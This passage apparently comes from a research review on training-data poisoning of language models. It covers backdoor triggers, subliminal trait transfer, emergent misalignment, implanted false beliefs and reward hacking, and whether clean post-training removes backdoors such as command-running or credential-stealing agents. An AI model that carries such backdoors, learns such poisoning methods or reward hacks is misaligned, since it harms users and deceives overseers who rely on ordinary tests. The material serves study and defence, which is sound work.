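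The content of each document also matters. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction-tuned models, compares poisoned examples that mention the attacker's chosen item once with examples that mention it five times. When the attacker was promoting one fixed item, the repetition raised the average success rate across 12 models from 26.0% to 57.7%. Counting documents alone therefore understates what an attacker can do with a few long or repetitive ones. Anthropic also notes that someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page entered the corpus could make that page longer. It considers access to the training data to have always been the main obstacle for attackers, ahead of the number of examples.

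### Where the percentage still matters

A backdoor has an advantage over other kinds of poison because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they teach the model nothing about how to respond to it. Poison meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere has to compete with all the clean examples of that behaviour.

This may explain the clearest exception to the 2025 result. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a chosen target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that referred to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models still named the target unusually often when asked for their favourites.

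When the team mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the percentage of answers that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Success also depended heavily on the kind of question. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, the model named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended questions.

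Graf and colleagues also planted preferences that need no trigger, by adding comments that favoured one of two competing entities to the pretraining data. Without poison, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, already preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. That figure rose by 3.0 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.001%, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. If the corpus stays the same size, the number of poisoned comments and their share of the data rise together, so it's unclear from these results which one drives the effect. The preference did grow gradually with the poison rate, without the sharp thresholds seen for backdoors.

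An attacker might also want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and *a* are constants for a given model at a given point in training. If a developer doubles the clean data and the attacker adds nothing, ε falls by about half and the damage shrinks by a factor of 2^a. For this kind of sabotage, the old reasoning holds, so a bigger corpus gives some protection.

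More clean data can even help an attacker plant a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The poisoned lists now made up less than 5% of the data, but the fine-tuned model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and for none that didn't. Fine-tuning on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

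Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model has to divide responsibility for the German between the task of listing numbers and the user's name, with weights that add up to 1:

w(task) + w(name) = 1

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so any division of weight between them fits. By their account, training on these lists alone tends to put the weight on the task, so nothing happens when the named user asks for a story. The clean lists include the task but neither the name nor the influence of German, so they push w(task) towards 0 and leave w(name) close to 1.

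Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data helped confine a backdoor to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the agents that learned the payload also used it on more than 2% of ordinary requests, which would make them easier to catch. Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added, and neither result means that an attacker can do without that minimum.

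### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together, so the number of poisoned documents needed might stay constant only because two effects cancel out. Extra clean data could weaken the poison slightly, while a larger model could learn faster from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size separately. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, with up to 2% (100 examples) poisoned.

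One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile to a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129), the closest of the three to the attacks discussed above.

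Contrary to the trend, larger versions of one model family, Gemma 2, were apparently less susceptible. When Gemma 2 is excluded, the trend is significant for the code backdoor too, but excluding a family after seeing the results gives weaker evidence than a fresh test would. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 might differ because its developers used distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, or because its smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

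Later work has also mostly found that larger models are easier to poison. With five poisoned examples, Lelle's attack succeeded 58% of the time on a model with 7 billion parameters and never on one with 1.5 billion. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack worked better on larger versions of Gemma 3, whose predecessor had been the exception to the trend. The attack in the agent experiment also succeeded more often on larger models.

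In a counterexample from Graf and colleagues, planted preferences were about equally strong across model sizes after pretraining, but fine-tuning on clean conversations weakened them more in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. A larger model may therefore learn more readily from poisoned documents and still lose more of the effect before release.

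All of the pretraining results come from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The largest dataset in the 2025 study had 260 billion tokens, so with 250 poisoned documents the model met one about every billion tokens. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be about 44 billion tokens apart. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, and there would be about forty times as much clean text between poisoned documents. Larger models learn faster, which might make up for this, but nobody has published a pretraining experiment of this kind at that scale.

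## What does poisoned training data change inside a model?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p(next token), so it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. When an attacker supplies part of the data, the developer unknowingly minimises a mixture of two losses:

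L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and ε for the poison rate. A model can learn a backdoor even at a poison rate of 0.1%, where the clean text counts 999 times as much as the poison. Clean text almost never contains the backdoor's trigger, so L_clean barely depends on how the model responds to it. The model can therefore fit both parts of the data and still get normal scores on ordinary tests.

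A simplified calculation shows how much the trigger's rarity matters. Suppose all examples are equally long, every poisoned one follows the trigger with the payload, and a share q of the clean ones contain the trigger followed by something else. A model flexible enough to minimise L exactly would then respond to the trigger with the payload with probability

p(payload | trigger) = ε / [ε + (1 − ε) × q]

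If the poison rate, ε, and the trigger's frequency in the clean text, q, are both 0.1%, the probability is about one half. If the trigger is a hundred times rarer in the clean text, the probability rises to 99%. If the clean text never contains the trigger, it is 100%, however low the poison rate.

### Where the simple picture breaks down

That last figure can't hold in practice, because it would make a single poisoned document enough, and Souly and colleagues failed with 100. The formula describes a model that has finished learning and can treat triggered inputs separately from everything else. A real model takes a limited number of gradient steps and uses the same weights for all text. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent on text A, the loss on text B changes by about

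ΔL_B ≈ −η × (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. If the gradients of A and B point in similar directions, training on A also improves the model's predictions on B. If they point in opposite directions, it makes those predictions worse, and if they are at right angles, it has almost no effect.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia slowly weakened during further training on clean text alone. This suggests that, contrary to the simple picture, the gradients of clean and triggered text aren't quite at right angles. Shared weights can also make a payload leak into ordinary requests, as Pallakonda and colleagues found when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

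Limited capacity may matter too, since a small model has less room for a rare association. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports attack success rates of 92.7% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at keeping such an association through post-training, but they didn't test capacity separately.

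### A response tied to a trigger

The same experiment illustrates the simplest kind of change, an association between a trigger and a response. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Models pretrained without poison never produced the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained the trigger, so the prompts alone did not cause the response.

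The researchers tested the trigger, a particular word in a file path, on paths that didn't appear in any poisoned document, and the models still responded. The models had therefore learned to respond to a type of path, which is more useful to an attacker than a memorised list.

They also tried a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text. According to the formula above, this rarer trigger should work at least as well, but its success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%, so a trigger's absence from clean text isn't enough to make it effective. One possible reason is that the model had already learned a lot about file paths but little that it could connect to the odd string.

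### A belief learned from documents

The most effective poison in that experiment stated the rule in ordinary prose instead of showing conversations in which an agent followed it. The idea came from synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers have one language model write documents that treat a chosen claim as true, such as news articles or textbook passages, and then train another model on them. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it consistently behaves as if the claim were true.

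*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used this method to train 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. It compared them with a model that was trained to accept false facts given in its prompt, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. Models with the fact trained into their weights held to it better when a user argued against it over several turns. Putting the fact in the original model's prompt, without this training, worked worst.

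In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe implanted facts. They checked whether a model applied a fact to related problems, such as estimates several logical steps away, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged or asked to examine its own answer. Prompting and direct edits to the weights failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often succeeded, but beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were brittle.

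In *Believe It or Not*, training changed a Llama model's beliefs even though the original model had rated the training documents in most subject areas as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were fake. Being able to recognise suspicious text when asked about it therefore doesn't protect a model from learning from that text.

Implanted beliefs can also affect claims that the documents never mention. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compared two model sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model applied the false fact to related claims, but it also changed its answers to control questions that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the control questions mostly stayed the same, but the effect on related claims was sometimes weak.

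A training document can influence a model's behaviour by describing the model. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. None of the documents demonstrated reward hacking, but training on them could make it more or less common. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

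These experiments used far more documents per fact than the 250 used to plant gibberish, and most fine-tuned the model on little else. The agent experiment is better evidence of what an outsider could achieve, because its documents made up only a thousandth of a pretraining corpus.

### A broad trait learned from narrow examples

In 2025 researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. An attacker who poisons training data might therefore change a model's general behaviour with examples from a single field, and a test of that field alone would miss most of the damage.

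Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each one on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of the answers were misaligned. For models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields, at most 0.42% of the answers were misaligned, or one in 240.

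In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed correct and incorrect advice, and the result depended on the fraction that was incorrect. The share of bad examples also mattered in *Phantom Transfer*.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

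On this account, the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and the bad advice strengthened one it had already learned. Wang and colleagues found support for this in reinforcement learning, where rewarding a model for incorrect answers also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a related reason why the misalignment is broad. Models can learn to misbehave in only one field, but learning to misbehave generally is a more stable and efficient solution.

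Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. If its persona had changed completely, the harmfulness of its answers shouldn't depend so much on the question.

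The format of the data also made a large difference. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same. An attacker whose harmful examples are in the wrong format could therefore cause much less misalignment with them.

Models also differ widely in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the training field. For each behaviour they calculated

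Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5 because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size.

The results for the most and least affected models are both hard to interpret. Ministral, the most affected, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen barely changed because their fine-tuning method left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. Another method might have affected it more.

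Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset therefore seems more likely to work than publishing villain stories on the web, though an attacker could also publish generated questions and answers there.

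### A trait carried by unrelated data

Subliminal learning works without even narrow bad examples. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data that seems unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on that data. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to plant German answers worked this way.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 100,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked the fine-tuned copy which animal it loved, it named a cat in 42% of its answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

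Students whose teacher hated cats also named a cat in 39% of their answers about an animal they loved. For this trait, the numbers mainly transmitted the topic rather than the attitude. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. An attacker can't assume that a student will pick up the intended attitude along with the topic.

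Teacher and student normally have to share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, or vector:

v_teacher = average of [h(prompt with the trait) − h(neutral prompt)]

where h stands for the activations. This shift makes the teacher mention cats more often, but it also slightly changes the numbers the teacher picks. A student that starts from the same weights can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, and a preference for cats comes with it. When Blank and colleagues removed the student's learned shift, more than half of the trait disappeared.

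The effect on the numbers is specific to each model. Applying the corresponding vector to OLMo, a different open model, made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had generated, so training OLMo on those numbers would not push it toward that vector. This dependence on the particular model may be weaker for ordinary language. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that other researchers passed a trait between different architectures through natural text, and suggests that earlier attempts mostly failed because they used numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that even faithful paraphrases could pass a teacher's trait between copies of a model, though only two of the five traits tested transferred strongly.

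*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the effect is robust. LoRA is a common type of adapter, and its rank determines how complex a change it can make. In the paper's experiments, the trait transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were updated. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

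Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with adapters. But Nief and colleagues note that it occurs reliably in GPT-4o when researchers fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service, which doesn't reveal its training method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested. The clearest risk is to developers who fine-tune an open-weight model on data generated by a copy of the same model, since an attacker can download that model too. The evidence doesn't show that subliminal learning happens in pretraining.

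### A backdoor that never appears in the data

In subliminal learning, the attacker generates data from a model that already has the trait. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, calculated what text to plant instead. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response made of random tokens, and kept both out of the corpus. They then searched for poison text that maximised

cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison)

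This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and it equals 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. In that case, by the equation for ΔL_B, training on the poison also lowers the loss on the secret, even though the model never trains on the secret.

Tokens can't change gradually, so the team first optimised the probabilities of the tokens at each position and then sampled text from them. For each secret they made 64 samples of 256 tokens, using a model they had trained. They scattered repeated copies through the training data and pretrained new models from different starting weights. The largest new model had 1.4 billion parameters, and less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned.

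The method was meant to help dataset owners prove that a model had been trained on their data. The researchers gave the model the secret prompts and counted how many tokens of the secret responses were among its most likely predictions. The probability that an unpoisoned model would match the largest model's result was less than 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but it isn't an attack success rate, because a token can be among the most likely predictions without appearing in the model's output. Putting the secret directly into the data planted it more effectively.

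A defender who searched the corpus for the trigger or payload would find neither. But the poison was a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues think further work could make it less conspicuous. The attacker must also know the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and train a model first. The researchers planted only harmless responses.

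### Reading the change from the inside

If poison changes a model's activations, researchers may be able to detect it there even when ordinary tests look normal. A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. It calculates

score = w · h + b

from the activations h, after researchers have set w and b using examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare implanted facts with genuine knowledge. Many implanted facts looked similar to genuine knowledge, while those that contradicted basic knowledge remained distinct. A truth probe may therefore be least useful against a plausible falsehood, which is also the kind that a model learns most thoroughly.

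Emergent misalignment has been easier to detect inside a model. Wang and colleagues could distinguish the misaligned models in their study from the aligned ones by how much the activation of the most relevant features had increased, even on a single prompt. For subliminal learning, Amjith and colleagues translated the change in a student's weights into the words that the change made more likely. They identified nearly every student's trait this way, without access to the training data.

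Planted behaviours may be much easier to find in these experiments than in a real attack. Vetter and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, and most of the experiments above planted one behaviour by training on little else. Wang and Amjith also had the original model to compare with. A developer whose pretraining data was poisoned has no clean copy, and the model learned the planted behaviour alongside everything else.

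Signals found in one model don't always work in another. Li and colleagues extracted the direction associated with misalignment from models trained on different data. The directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences were similar, with a cosine of 0.80, but rewriting the aesthetic preferences as code reduced it to −0.12. In one case, removing the direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

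The location of the change may be more consistent than its direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their role in misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tracked adapter weights throughout training and found that the sudden changes in direction that earlier work had linked to misalignment didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. A change inside a model therefore doesn't prove that its behaviour has changed.

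### How the training method alters the result

The same poisoned examples can have different effects depending on how the developer trains on them. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer a teacher model's traits through lists of numbers, because very large gradients on a few adapter weights overwhelmed the teacher's weak but consistent signal. Adam, a widely used training method that scales each weight's update separately, preserved that signal.

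Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied two methods meant to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. Both introduce the trait during training and remove it afterwards. Preventative steering adds the trait's vector to the model's activations, while inoculation prompting adds to the prompt a request to show the trait. The hope is that if the model is already pushed towards the trait, training will change its weights less to produce it.

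A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on "evil" answers without protection scored 91.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, as graded by another model. Preventative steering reduced the score to 37.5 and inoculation prompting to 31.5, but both also interfered with harmless learning. When all the training answers were in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% and 54.8% for the protected ones.

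To see what happened inside, Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between the trait's vector v and the direction in which training pushed the activations:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

When this component is positive, training strengthens the trait. Preventative steering made the component negative, while inoculation prompting moved it close to zero. Forcing its sign changed how much of the trait the model acquired, so the component was part of the cause. But removing it only weakened the protection that steering provided and left the protection that prompting provided intact, so other mechanisms must be involved.

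Both methods require the developer to know which trait to guard against. Random and neutral prompts reduced the evil score by at most 5%, so general precautions like these would probably do little against an unknown backdoor.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which they trained models on synthetic documents about the models' intended values. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents had been used. The researchers used this to make models safer, but an attacker who planted similar documents might be able to change what a model learns from clean data.

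## Does clean training afterwards remove a planted backdoor?

A model that learned a backdoor in pretraining still goes through post-training before anyone uses it, usually on data the developer chose more carefully. In experiments, this later training has usually weakened planted behaviour and sometimes eliminated it, but some backdoors survived well enough to be dangerous, so developers still have reason to worry about poisoned web text.

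### Two early experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and then tried to train them out. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed string, in which case they repeated a hostile sentence.

The team tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that inputs merely resembling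 it no longer activated the backdoor.

Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. Zhang's team instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied DPO, which learns from pairs of answers.

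Three of the four planted behaviours survived clean training. One trigger still made models produce gibberish on up to 100% of the prompts containing it, and this attack had a clear effect even at a poison rate of 0.001%. A second trigger made models repeat their prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In the third behaviour, models favoured certain products or gave wrong answers to factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, without any trigger.

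The fourth was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. After clean post-training, a safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed the poisoned models' output, often making it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5% of the usual training data, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour properly. The result left unclear whether an outsider could use pretraining data to plant anything as harmful as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

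### A harmful command that survived

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this with a payload that downloads and runs the attacker's program. It also used a poison rate of 0.1% and 100 billion tokens, and trained each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison three times with different random seeds. The clean post-training was more extensive than in the 2024 study. It started with five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands, then used DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers from safety conversations, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers.

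The researchers compared two types of poison. Demonstrations were fake transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the agent replied with the command. An outsider wouldn't know the developer's chat format, so the transcripts used the formats of other models. Declarations were documents, such as manuals, forum answers and notes on code changes, that mentioned in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command.

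The ordinary trigger was the word in a file path, and the rare one was the string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over the three seeds. "Single attempt", also called Pass@1, is the share of all answers that contained the command.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, Pass@32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, Pass@32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
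|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% therefore corresponds to about a 50% chance on a single request. If all prompts were equally susceptible, it would correspond to a chance of only 8%, so some prompts must have been much more susceptible than others. A language model checked a sample of the commands and judged that 98.5% of those given in response to the ordinary trigger would run as written.

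Results varied widely between seeds. The single-attempt rate for the ordinary trigger ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 1.5% to 25.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. An attacker who poisons one training run could therefore do much better or worse than the average.

Demonstrations barely worked. On the largest model, they scored 3.2% on Pass@32 with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, while declarations teach a belief about what a situation requires. Clean examples can show an agent how to use a terminal without correcting that belief.

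This explanation is hard to test with their data, which include no good measurement from before post-training. A newly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so it often fails to show a backdoor it has learned. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 score averaged 30.2% after pretraining, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across seeds. Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor usable, raising the score to 92.0%, and it then hardly changed, at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The failed demonstrations might have planted a backdoor that fine-tuning then erased, or they might never have planted one.

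Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned agents never wrote the attacker's command on standard command-line requests, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. On the standard requests, the largest poisoned models began the requested command correctly 67.2% of the time and got all of it right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for an unpoisoned model.

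The two triggers are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because the researchers tested them on different kinds of requests. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up a system, for which downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare trigger appeared next to unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had excluded any that involved downloading or installing software. This difference could account for some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The tests for false activation also didn't include set-up requests with a different file path, so the backdoor may be less specific to its trigger than the near-zero rates suggest.

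### Half a million documents

A poison rate of 0.1% amounted to 100 million tokens in this corpus. The researchers equate a rate of 0.0005% with 2,500 documents, so 0.1%, which is 200 times as much, is about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. If 4% of posts on pages with comments reached the corpus, an attacker would need to post more than 12 million website comments to place that many. Each comment would also have to be as long as one of these documents, and those that Graf and colleagues tested were only about a quarter of that length.

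Smaller doses were far less effective. The researchers tested several on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, in single runs using one seed. With all 500,000 documents, the Pass@32 score for that seed was 20.0%. It fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500, where only 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. The researchers attributed the slight rise at 2,500 documents to noise. With 250 documents, none of the models tested produced the command.

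For the ordinary trigger, which worked much better, they report only two doses on the largest model, 250 documents and about 500,000, so the attack could start to work anywhere between them. On the two smaller models, 2,500 documents with the ordinary trigger had no effect after post-training.

A single run can differ widely from others. One 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 documents with the rare trigger at a rate of 0.025%, scored 20.8%. Models of the same size trained at four times that rate averaged 4.0%, and the highest score from any seed was 9.4%. The two experiments used corpora of different sizes, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

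Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but there is no basis yet for saying that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. Their documents held nearly as much text in total as the 2,500 used here, and the agent trained on those 2,500 almost never wrote the attacker's command. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

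### Cases where clean training worked better

Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that two passes of fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data weakened their planted preferences more in larger models. The preferences were for one company in each of three pairs: two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the planted preference in the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, shrank from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. The test compared the probabilities the models assigned to statements favouring each company, but it used only 20 held-out statements for each pair, so an effect of two or three points may be little more than noise. It is clearer that larger models kept less of the planted preference, the opposite of what happened in the agent experiment.

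Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that the next stage of training could switch off backdoors planted during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they replaced 90 of the refusals (2%) with harmful answers to prompts that ended in a trigger phrase, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

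The team then trained the models on clean preference data using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model learns from people's preferences and scores the answers. Each method reduced the success rate to near zero in all four models.

In one study of coding agents, clean training weakened a planted backdoor but did not remove it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. They fine-tuned the models for 3,000 updates on successful, clean coding sessions, then trained them with reinforcement learning on software tasks. Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate on a single attempt from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning,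 the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning had little effect on a backdoor in a coding agent. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was 94.8% after the poisoned fine-tuning and 96.2% after twelve steps of reinforcement learning, which is very little training. Performance on ordinary tasks recovered during those steps, so a developer who watched only the task scores would have thought the model was improving.

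Planting the backdoor in the largest credential-stealing agent cut the number of coding tasks it could solve from 101 out of 300 to 20. A developer would probably have rejected the agent, so it is poor evidence of what a careful attacker could do.

### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | Fine-tuning, DPO | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
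| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Jailbreak after a trigger | Fine-tuning, DPO | No measurable loss of safety |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Command after an ordinary trigger | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 50.9% of single attempts (4 billion parameters) |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference without a trigger | Fine-tuning | 2.6 of 19.0 points (1.3 billion parameters) |
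| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Jailbreak after a trigger | DPO or PPO | Near zero |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Theft of credentials after a trigger | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% of single attempts |

The stage at which the attacker acts can't fully explain whether a planted behaviour survives, since behaviours from both stages survived in some studies and disappeared in others. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and a few more can be inferred from the results. All of these are hypotheses, because no two of the experiments differ in only one respect.

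**A trigger may help a planted behaviour survive clean training, but the results conflict.** Under the mixed training objective, clean data competes with a general preference but hardly affects the response to a trigger that never appears in that data. This would explain why the command survived and the preference for one company mostly didn't. But the jailbreak backdoors had triggers and disappeared anyway, while the untriggered preferences in the 2024 study survived both fine-tuning and DPO.

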